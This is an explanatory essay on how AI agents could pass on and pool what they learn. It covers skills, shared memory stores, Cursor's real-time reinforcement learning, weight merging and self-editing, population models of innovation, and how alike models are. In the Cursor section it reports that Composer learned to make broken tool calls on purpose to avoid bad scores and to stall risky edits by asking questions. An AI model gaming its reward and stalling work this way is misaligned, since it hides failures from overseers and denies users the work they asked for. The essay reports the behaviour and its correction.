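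Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that notes were so limited. He pointed out that an instance can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, look up far more and build tools, and that its user can reset it to the same starting state as often as they like. For the vanishing optimisation, he suggested recording the reason in a code comment. He was confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone.

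An AI instance can run code that an earlier instance wrote, which a student can't do with an earlier student's notes. Developers now package instructions and code as skills. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and often scripts, templates or reference material. The agent at first sees only the skill's name and a short description, and opens the rest if it looks useful.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in community collections. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills curated by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues think skills help most where training data contains little of the relevant know-how. If so, skills may work well for new knowledge, which training data doesn't contain.

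With three of the combinations, they also had agents write their own skills. These agents did worse than agents with no skills.

| Software and model | No skills | Curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | about 35% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | about 35% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | about 25% |

Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some spent effort on writing that they needed for the task, and some followed wrong instructions that were stated confidently. But the agents wrote these skills before attempting the tasks, so they had no experience to record. The experiment shows that a model gains nothing by writing down what it already knows, but it did not test whether agents can pass on discoveries.

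Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, tested skills that an agent developed from experience. The agent studied logs of failed attempts, drafted new versions of a skill and tried them out. A separate reviewer rejected any version that made no real change or that agents never opened. With the model GPT-6 Luna, the resulting skills had a pass rate of 60.7% on 83 of the SkillsBench tasks, against 56.4% for human-curated skills. GPT-6 Luna both wrote and used the skills, without help from a stronger model. The agent's method for improving skills was itself a skill, which it had improved in the same way. When the agent used the method without first improving it, the pass rate was 55.9%, slightly below that of the human-curated skills.

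One instance's experience can help others through a text file, provided someone tests the file. Copying the file takes seconds, and models from other companies can read it too. It omits anything the writer couldn't put into words or didn't think to mention.

### Shared memory

A skill helps only the instances that have it. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) describes agents that keep rediscovering solutions already found in other systems, and proposes a common repository for records of their work. Anthropic sells something similar, and its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes file stores that several agents can read and edit at the same time. A company can restrict who edits each store, a log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version if a bad lesson gets in.

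In May 2026, Anthropic added a process it calls dreaming, which runs on a schedule, reviews many agents' sessions for recurring mistakes and useful working habits, and reorganises the shared memory accordingly (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). Compaction, by contrast, covers only a single conversation with a single agent (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

In Anthropic's announcements, the retailer Rakuten reported 97% fewer first-pass errors with memory, and Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, reported that completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming. A sixfold rise is only possible from a starting rate of about 17% or less, so Harvey's agents must have been failing most of these tests. They may have failed for a few recurring reasons, such as awkward file types, and shared notes should help most with repeated failures like these. Both results may not be typical, because companies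 tend to advertise their happiest customers.

Shared stores need upkeep, which can introduce errors. *OpenKAGE* (2026) presents a system in which a program collects the agents' written lessons every few days and merges different wordings of the same insight. The program records whether several agents have confirmed a lesson, and if two observations conflict, it checks whether one holds by day and the other by night. Each rewording could cause the kind of drift that Hintze and colleagues saw in their picture loop. Skills stored as code skip this step, and agents run the originals unchanged.

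Large stores are also harder to search. *SkillOS* (2026) predicts that the main difficulty will shift from deciding what to save to finding the right piece when an agent needs it. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) adds that when many users contribute, duplicates can crowd out other entries, because an agent can retrieve only a few. Even an intact file is of no use if no agent retrieves it. Nobody has settled what to do with a shared skill that helps one agent but hinders another.

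### Training on past work

Knowledge in the weights needs no search, because every instance already has it. AI companies have mostly added such knowledge when releasing a new version, every few months. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does so much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company updates its coding model, Composer, from its users' reactions. Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

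Each round starts with billions of tokens of interactions. Software turns users' reactions into rewards, calculates a change to all the weights and tests the new version for regressions. If it passes, Cursor deploys it. The round takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, code edits stayed in place 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab, the model that suggests code as people type, and collect data for the next step.

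This spreads a lesson to every user within hours, but it passes on only what shows up across many sessions. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and needs large batches of data. If one instance discovers an odd bug in an obscure software library, the next update will barely reflect it. A shared memory store would be a much better way to pass on that discovery.

Bad habits spread as fast as good ones. Cursor at first threw away training examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

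### Merging and editing weights

A company could let copies learn separately and then average their weights, as Hinton described, instead of pooling records and training one model. Pathways AI proposes giving every user an agent that learns from them, merging all the agents' weights, and repeating the cycle. The paper notes that merging often recovers much of what the separate models could do. But averaging still dilutes what only a few copies have learned. Pathways AI also predicts that privacy and security will rule out merging between companies, so what the agents learn would stay inside each company.

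Separate weights also take more computing to run. In August 2026, Patel estimated in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that a model like DeepSeek V3 makes full use of its hardware only when it handles more than 2,400 requests at once. Someone with a private set of weights might need over 100 times as much computing per answer as with shared weights. A large firm could send its own version enough requests to avoid this, but an individual couldn't.

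Changing a model's weights can also damage what it has already learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Prosaic Continual Learning* says that attempts to update a model during use usually cause this, or have too little data to make more than very small changes. It argues that context and saved memories are enough for most practical purposes. The startup Engram, whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, instead wants to put a team's knowledge directly into the weights. Forgetting needn't be permanent, since the old weights can be kept on disk, but an instance can't use both sets at once.

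The newest approach lets the model edit its own weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a way to run code. The model was not allowed to use ordinary training, but it could examine its internal activity, write new values into its weights and compare the edited version with the original on practice problems. In the main experiment, software tested each finished edit once on reserved problems, and the model decided whether to submit it.

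In five of eight such sessions, the model withdrew its edit. It submitted edits in the other three, and the best raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another raised it by 4.0 points. Smaller models from the same family failed. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit, the one with 4 billion broke its test copy and withdrew, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

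The best edit was fairly modest. It added 0.5 to one group of settings throughout the network, after which fewer answers were cut off at the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached that limit. The edited model reached an answer more often, but there is little sign that it knew more mathematics. A second experiment also involved repair. Fan and colleagues overwrote a small block of weights in a copy with noise, so that it solved nothing. The undamaged model then found the fault and repaired the copy enough to score 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage.

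These edits are an excellent way to spread a lesson, because an instruction like "Add 0.5 to these settings" fits on one line and anyone with the same model can apply it exactly. The same instruction would be meaningless for a model of another design. Finding a good edit is the hard part, and the edits don't yet build on each other because every session started from the original weights.

### What if every copy could learn from all the others?

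In a 2025 essay, Patel is sceptical about existing models but thinks later ones could be far more capable. People get good at their jobs mainly through practice. If a model learned from practice as well as people do, its copies could practise every job in the economy at once and the model could combine everything they learned, which no human can do. Patel concludes that such a model might quickly become superintelligent even if nobody improved its algorithms any further, and calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

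The argument needs both individual learning and pooling to work well. If copies learned little individually, they would have little to pool. If they learned like people but couldn't combine their lessons, the result would be an enormous number of good employees, each learning separately.

Patel himself qualified the idea in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. The first thousand copies to work as consultants would learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see almost nothing the others had missed. He expected continual learning to arrive gradually and take another 5 to 10 years to reach human level. He also expected rivals to copy each advance too soon for any company to gain a lead they couldn't close.

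The benefit of adding copies shrinks more slowly when useful lessons are rarer. If each copy has one chance in 10,000 of meeting a situation in a given month, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of a thousand copies will meet it, while with a million copies it is practically certain. In a job with many rare but important situations, adding copies would therefore keep helping even when there were already many.

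In August 2026, Patel wrote about what would follow if a model changed every day through millions of sessions. Testing it once before release would mean much less, and Patel would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections. Developers would need new ways to keep a changing model well behaved and to stop malicious users from introducing bad behavior into the shared version. AI systems would become more varied because they would have different experiences. The leading company would pull further ahead because it would have more users to learn from, a prediction that is in tension with what Patel had written in December. Companies would also release their best models sooner, customers would find it harder to switch to a system that hadn't learned about them, and developers would offer incentives to anyone who let a model train on their work.

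Mowshowitz agreed with Patel that continual learning was unsolved but thought less depended on it. Patel had guessed that if AI progress stopped in 2025, under a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Mowshowitz thought that existing systems would transform the economy anyway, because companies would redesign work around what those systems could do. Employers spend years training people (a doctor in America needs more than a decade), and hardly anyone had put comparable effort into an AI system. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as well as a human does. Mowshowitz leaned towards an earlier date.

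Mowshowitz and Patel could both be right. A model whose weights never change could be worth trillions of dollars, but it would never accumulate knowledge on its own. If its users save good notes and skills, the system as a whole does accumulate knowledge, which is closer to Mowshowitz's view than to Patel's.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took a position between them in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He suggested that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could do too. AI systems were worse than people at reliably judging their own work and at learning from few examples, but they were improving at both. He estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations of computation and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, enough for over 3,000 lifetimes. A model that learned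 as efficiently as a person from that much experience would be far more capable than any human. If efficient learning needs much more computation per example, the change would be slower.

Some people at Anthropic expected continual learning to be solved much sooner. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seemed, and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. That solution doesn't seem to have arrived. In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as something to come, and Chan gave a talk at that summer's ICML machine-learning conference, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, whose full title includes a question about what happens "after we solve continual learning". Memory stores and Cursor's five-hour updates are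 partial solutions.

### Does low fidelity for new knowledge hold AI back?

AI systems lose new knowledge far more easily than old knowledge. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a model's weights and its context as two excellent memories with no pathway between them. Cursor has built a limited one. But most of the loss happens before anyone saves the lesson, and this affects accumulation differently from poor copying.

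Suppose that agents save only a share c of what they discover, and apply this to Lewis and Laland's list of traits. Under the earlier simplification that every event other than a loss is a usable discovery, the expected change per event is

c(1 − r₄) − r₄

The list grows if the loss rate r₄ is below c/(1 + c). If agents save everything, the threshold is 0.5, as before. If they save a tenth of their discoveries, it is about 0.09, and if they save one in a hundred, about 0.01. People who relied on memory could not keep losses that low, but it is quite achievable with files because owners rarely have to delete anything. Old entries that agents can't find, or that no longer apply, also count as losses, though. At that saving rate, knowledge would build up about a hundredth as fast as it would if agents saved everything. Poor saving therefore acts mostly like a low innovation rate, and a population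 with durable storage can be past the threshold despite it.

Lessons that many instances learn will still get saved. If 500 instances independently make the same discovery and each has a 1% chance of saving it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. A discovery that only one instance makes has a 99% chance of being lost. Dreaming and Cursor's training add to this bias toward common discoveries, because both look for patterns that recur across many sessions. A proof or a program is fairly safe even if only one instance finds it, because the user asked for it and will usually keep it. The dead ends and half-formed hunches behind it mostly disappear with the context, so the next instance to work on a similar problem has to start without them.

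## What does a larger population of AI agents add?

AI agents lose much of what they learn at work, but a company can run a great many of them at once. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes companies in which AI systems as capable as people do all the work, including the management, though Patel is only 25% sure that the description is roughly right. Such a firm could run a million copies of its best engineer, or put copies of a small team that had worked well together on a thousand projects. Patel expects innovation to speed up because of "massive population size and perfect knowledge transfer". A larger population makes more lucky mistakes and tries more experiments, and every agent can have the results immediately. Patel adds that, going by thousands of years of history, population size is the key input to how fast a society comes up with ideas.

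Patel quotes Henrich, and his argument is essentially Henrich's model with perfect copying. But N in that model counts independent learners, and a million copies of one engineer have the same training and habits, and probably the same blind spots. Patel lists as an advantage that a company the size of Google could follow one coherent vision. That would make the company easier to manage, but in Henrich's model a population improves only when someone does something different that turns out better.

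### How many agents can run at once?

Once a company has trained a model, the number of copies it can run depends on its hardware. Each agent needs chips to calculate its next words and fast memory to hold its context.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run at the same time. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips, for 2025 through 2027 to work out how many top-end Nvidia chips manufacturers could build and how many agents those chips could serve. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents on the most capable models. With cheap models, the upper bound is nearly 2 billion, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Li and Bye say that agents on this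 scale could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers combined, though delays in building data centres could postpone this.

A year earlier, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that a company like OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covered only tasks that AI could already do. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while the raw computing capacity of the chips had grown 2.6-fold.

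### A million learners or a billion

Henrich's formula, derived earlier, gives the change in average skill per generation as −α + β(0.577 + ln N). For a skill with α/β = 7, it gives these results:

| Independent learners | Change per generation |
|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8β |
| 616 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2.8β |
| 1 million | 7.4β |
| 100 million | 12.0β |
| 1 billion | 14.3β |

Increasing the number of learners from a million to a billion less than doubles the rate of progress. Growth models of research also have diminishing returns to parallel work. The rate varies little across Epoch AI's range, since 33 million independent learners would gain 10.9β per generation and 171 million would gain 12.5β. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year and every new agent were independent, each year would add about 1.5β to the rate.

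Dispersion matters more in a large population, because the formula multiplies it by the logarithm of N. If β halves while α stays the same, progress with a million learners falls from 7.4β to 0.2β (measured in the original β). That loss is slightly larger than the gain from a thousandfold increase in learners. With 100 learners, the same change reduces progress by only 2.6β. Zhong and colleagues also found this pattern in simulations of people who use AI for creative work, where letting the AI do most of the work held larger populations back more than smaller ones.

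### A million copies with a hundred approaches

Now suppose that a million copies use only 100 independent approaches, with 10,000 copies following each one and all 10,000 getting the same result. The best result among the million is then the best of 100, so the population behaves like 100 learners. That is below the critical 616, so its skill falls by 1.8β per generation. Adding copies helps only if some of them bring a new approach.

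Treating similar copies as clusters is a simplification. Two copies that follow the same approach will still carry it out a little differently, if only because models choose their words partly at random. If results vary a fifth as much within each cluster as they do between approaches, the best of 10,000 copies adds about 0.2β × ln 10,000, or 1.8β, and the population roughly holds steady. However, the figure of 100 approaches may be too high, because the formula assumes 100 fresh draws every generation, and a model with fixed weights may well propose the same 100 each time.

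When agents can fall back on an exact copy, similarity among them greatly slows progress but doesn't reverse it. In that case, 100 independent learners gain about 0.09β per generation on average, roughly one-eightieth of what a million gain.

### Do larger human populations innovate more?

Patel's appeal to history is shakier than the essay suggests. The best-known evidence for it is *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, in which Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Hawaii therefore had 250 times the population but only five to six times as many kinds of tool, which is the sort of weak dependence a logarithm would produce. But ten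 islands is a small sample, and Hawaii's population was far larger than the rest.

Experiments can rule out other differences between societies as explanations. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (Derex, Beugin and colleagues, 2013), groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people made arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. The larger groups were better at preserving the complicated net design and at improving the simpler arrowhead.

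Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*. In their experiment, 543 people built paper planes, most of them after seeing those made by one, two or four people from the previous generation. People who saw more planes had better ones available to copy, yet flight distances improved over the generations only when people saw a single predecessor's plane. The researchers suspect that seeing several planes overloaded people's working memory, so they couldn't pick out and copy the best one.

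In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) objected that learners in Henrich's model copy the best person in the entire population, whereas people in small traditional societies seem to learn mostly from their parents and other close relatives. Vaesen and colleagues also argued that the archaeological and ethnographic record doesn't support a general effect of population size.

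Fay and colleagues and Vaesen and colleagues both raise objections about how people find and copy the best example, which software can often do better. A program that measures flight distance can rank a million planes as easily as four, and any agent in a company can read the winning design. AI populations may therefore benefit from size more reliably than human ones where such a test exists. Where good work is hard to recognise, they could have the same trouble as the people with four planes.

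### How alike are AI models?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users of a chatbot, such as for a slogan or a story idea. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and asked each model for 50 answers to each. They compared the answers using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Two texts with the same meaning have a similarity near 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models from Alibaba's Qwen family gave the same nine words.

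These figures suggest much more convergence than there is, because answers to the same request score as similar even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers to the same request that expressed plainly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Across up to 50 requests, the typical similarity was about 0.70 to 0.72. Much of that comes from the language, topic, rough length and chatbot tone that such answers share. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in the data of Jiang and colleagues, even though those answers were generated with a sampling setting designed to increase variety. Some real convergence therefore remains.

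Nobody knows how this compares with people. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers through a crowdsourcing site but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. People have also long compared time to a river, so models that keep producing this metaphor may just be imitating us.

For Henrich's model, a count of distinct ideas is more useful than a similarity score. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, collected 50 answers from each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% included a river. They calculated an effective number of ideas, defined as e raised to the entropy of the ideas' shares, which is 3 if three ideas are equally common. It was 6.2 for all the answers, but only 1.9 for the 617 that offered a single metaphor. Across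 twelve topics, a different labelling of the answers gave 3.3.

This makes 100 independent approaches look optimistic, but a count based on entropy gives little weight to rare ideas, and the best of N is often a rare idea. Twenty-three comparisons each appeared in fewer than seven answers. An idea that appears once in 750 answers would appear about 1,300 times in a million. A large population can therefore find many more than six ideas, if something picks out the good ones. Results for metaphors also may not apply to engineering or mathematics, where agents can test their ideas and change course.

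### Shared errors

Another way to measure effective population size is to ask how often agents give the same answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used a formula from survey statistics:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two agents, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for identical ones. If ρ stays the same as the team grows, N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.01, a million agents are equivalent to about 100 independent ones.

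Most of their tests used small open models. Up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered each question separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own twice. However many copies debated, they never counted as more than about 1.2 independent agents on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, or 1.8 on mathematics problems. When 30 copies reconsidered their own answers without seeing anyone else's, they counted as about 6 on the mathematics problems. Accuracy on these problems rose from 10% to between 26% and 28%. Debate did no better than solitary revision and mainly made the agents more alike.

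Larger and more capable models agreed even more. Five debating copies of Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, counted as 1.02 agents. Some of this agreement is harmless, since agents that are usually right will usually agree, and the measure counts agreement on correct answers as redundancy.

These numbers also don't apply directly to Henrich's model, because the formula measures how much extra agents improve an average or a vote, while progress in Henrich's model depends on the population's best member. Suppose that half the variation in results is common to all agents and half is individual, so that ρ = 0.5. A million agents then improve a vote only as much as two independent agents would. But their individual results still scatter about 71% as widely as those of independent agents (the square root of a half), and the best of a million lies far above the average. In Henrich's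 formula, the population would gain about 3β per generation. That is less than half of the 7.4β for a million independent learners, but a population of two would lose skill. A shared bias is therefore much more harmful when agents vote than when they search and can test what they find.

### What happens when agents split the work?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent. Some teams had a coordinator, some debated as equals, and some did both. In "independent" teams, members never communicated, and a program just joined their outputs together.

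| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The percentages for teams are changes relative to the single agent's rate. Averaged over everything, teams did 0.3% worse.

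Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator had one agent research the recipe, a second check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third craft the wall. The messages between them used tokens that the third agent needed for reasoning.

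Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, which Kim and colleagues consider their most robust result. They tried teams of up to nine agents. Performance peaked at seven agents with the weaker of two Google models, and at fewer with the stronger one when the agents worked as equals. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar turning point in app development, where tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

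These results don't directly contradict Patel or Henrich. Kim and colleagues divided a fixed budget among more agents, whereas a growing population brings more computing. The budget was also small, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. More important, the independent teams could not choose the best result. In Henrich's model, all the benefit of a large population comes from that choice, so it isn't surprising that teams without it did badly.

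*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) examined voting and debate, and found diminishing returns from adding agents whether or not they were all the same. Variety reliably improved performance only when it was among correct lines of reasoning, not when agents were wrong in different ways.

### How can developers restore variety?

The easiest way to get more varied answers is to change the instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. One told the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. With the two strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that fitted any category. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase could be due to chance. Better prompts seem to make the most common idea less dominant,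 but they don't clearly add new ones.

Mixing models from different developers helps somewhat more. When Bertalanič and Fortuna built debating teams from equal parts of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, the ceiling rose from 1.2 to 1.9 on one set of multiple-choice questions, from 1.2 to 1.8 on the other and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the mathematics. But mixing models can also lower a team's scores. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model, while mixed teams of equals scored 2.0 points higher. There are also only a few dozen developers to choose from, and many of them train on much the same data.

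Developers can also keep agents from seeing too much of each other's work. Henrich's model treats β as fixed, so learners who all copy the best person still scatter as widely as ever, but AI agents may scatter less. *SWARMRESEARCH* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that share a memory of everything the group has tried. As soon as one finds a better solution, the others drop their own ideas and refine that one. A single agent does much the same on a long task, because its context fills up with small refinements to its first promising approach.

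In their system, each agent works on its own branch, a separate version of the program, and sees only that branch's history. A coordinating agent sees summaries of everything and decides which branches to extend and when to start again from scratch. Virk and colleagues tested the system on 15 problems with measurable scores in mathematics, computer systems and programming contests. With the same budget of $50 per problem, it beat CORAL, a system in which four agents share a memory, on 10 problems and tied on 2. Each system ran only once per problem, so some of the differences could be luck, and several of the gaps in mathematics were very small. The agents on separate branches also changed about three times as many lines of code per attempt, which suggests that they were trying different approaches.

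In one case, the agents had to speed up a language model's output. A system that ran a single agent for about 12 hours made it 1.8 times as fast, and CORAL made it 2.3 times as fast. The agents on separate branches made it 4.6 times as fast, although the model's accuracy on test questions fell from 65.8% to 60.6%. The best improvement, processing several texts together, came from the 23rd agent to finish, which had started afresh after earlier agents had put a lot of work into other approaches.

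Virk and colleagues also tested how best to divide 60 attempts between agents working in parallel and successive rounds of improvement. The best fixed split varied across the five problems, with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 20 agents. A split of 30 agents with two rounds each was never the best, because the agents had too little time to develop what they found. A coordinator that could change the number of agents during a run beat the best fixed split on four of the five problems, usually with fewer than ten agents at a time.

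But keeping agents apart only helps them explore the approaches they can think of. Virk and colleagues say their system doesn't make the underlying models more creative, and that its solutions still tend to be variations on known techniques. In the speed-up task, the successful ideas already existed elsewhere, and the few that seemed to be new worked poorly.

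## Can AI systems supply the innovation?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and several co-authors argue that language models are excellent at passing on what people already know but poor at discovering anything new. If they are right, perfect copying and millions of agents won't add much to what a population knows. In Lewis and Laland's simulation, a population that loses no traits and invents none keeps the same number of traits.

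*Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a string-pulling technique spread from one bumblebee that knew it to most of the foragers in its colony, though hardly any bee worked it out alone. Singh and colleagues criticize researchers for concentrating on social learning and neglecting the other things culture needs, including innovation.

### The case that AI only transmits

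Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, define imitation as reproducing existing knowledge and skills. Imitation can also extend them slightly, as when someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf infers that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Innovation goes beyond anything the learner has seen, and Yiu and colleagues think it depends on contact with the world. A child or a scientist guesses what causes what, acts on the guess and revises it if the result is different from what they expected. A language model learns to predict text that people have written, and this training does not favour true sentences over common ones.

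The experiment used everyday objects to test the idea. Suppose you have to draw a circle without a compass, and you can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round bottom you can trace. In a comparison task, participants only had to say which object goes best with a compass, and the right answer was the ruler.

| | Which object goes with the tool? | Which object can replace it? |
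|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random guessing would score 33% on either task. The model text-davinci-003 scored far lower on replacing the tool, presumably because it chose the ruler by association. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released only about four months later, came within ten percentage points of the children on both tasks. That is surprising if learning from text can never bring a model close to a small child's performance, though Yiu and colleagues point out that GPT-4 had also learned from images and human feedback.

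The other test used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when the right blocks are on it. Sometimes one block is enough and sometimes it takes a combination, so a player has to discover both the kind of rule and which blocks count. Four-year-olds figured this out by playing with the machine. Yiu and colleagues then described the children's trials in words to ChatGPT and two Google models, PaLM and LaMDA, which failed to find the right rule. The language models could not try blocks themselves, so this tested whether they could learn from somebody else's experiments. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by acting, also did badly despite far more training than any child gets. Some language models cited the researchers' earlier articles on blickets as the source of their answers.

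Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, classed large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses facts about supply and demand that no buyer could collect. A large model similarly condenses a mass of text, so someone who asks it for a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants. Such technologies can transform a society, as print did, but only if people keep supplying new material. They wrote that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." They expected large models to be least accurate in rare or entirely new situations, and they thought that more data and computing power would not turn them into agents that find things out.

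They did concede that large models might speed up science by connecting ideas that no single person had brought together. Connecting ideas in this way is a form of combination, which did more for a culture than either modification or novel invention in Lewis and Laland's main set of simulations, so a machine that could only combine ideas would still be a powerful source of new traits.

### What AI has discovered since

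In 2026, AI systems solved many open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI published more than 370 results on a single day in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of them came from a single prompt. Sorting a few of the year's results by Lewis and Laland's three creative processes helps test the argument that AI only transmits, which would allow small modifications and perhaps combinations, but hardly inventions.

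One example of a modification is a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. Computer scientists already had an algorithm that took slightly more than linear time (time proportional to the size of the network). It exceeded linear time by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist. They also had a linear-time algorithm that relied on random choices. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published the first linear-time algorithm that doesn't. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this had been a huge open problem for decades. Aaronson quotes the three as saying that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated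 the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

The new algorithm will save hardly any time in practice, and judged by its result alone, it refines a method that already worked very well. But experts had looked for it for decades, so a small improvement in usefulness can be very difficult to find. Lewis and Laland's simulation has no variable for this difficulty.

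The proof of VP ≠ VNP looks more like a combination. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that some formulas have no short recipe made of additions and multiplications. His main example was the permanent. For a grid of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, both have an enormous number of terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so a computer needs only about n³ steps for an n × n grid. The best recipe for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps. At n = 100, the determinant takes about a million steps and the permanent about 10³⁰.

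Valiant's conjecture says that no recipe for the permanent is polynomial, meaning that its length can't stay below n², n³ or any other fixed power of n. On 23 November, Anthropic published a proof that the length must grow at least as fast as

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

for some constant c. The exponent on the right keeps growing as n grows, so it eventually passes any fixed power. OpenAI published its own proof the same day, with a slightly weaker bound (5/4 in place of 4/3). According to Aaronson's first impression, both proofs shorten the supposed recipe by a difficult compression step and then finish with diagonalization. This is a method from the nineteenth century that proves something is missing from a list by building an object that differs from every entry.

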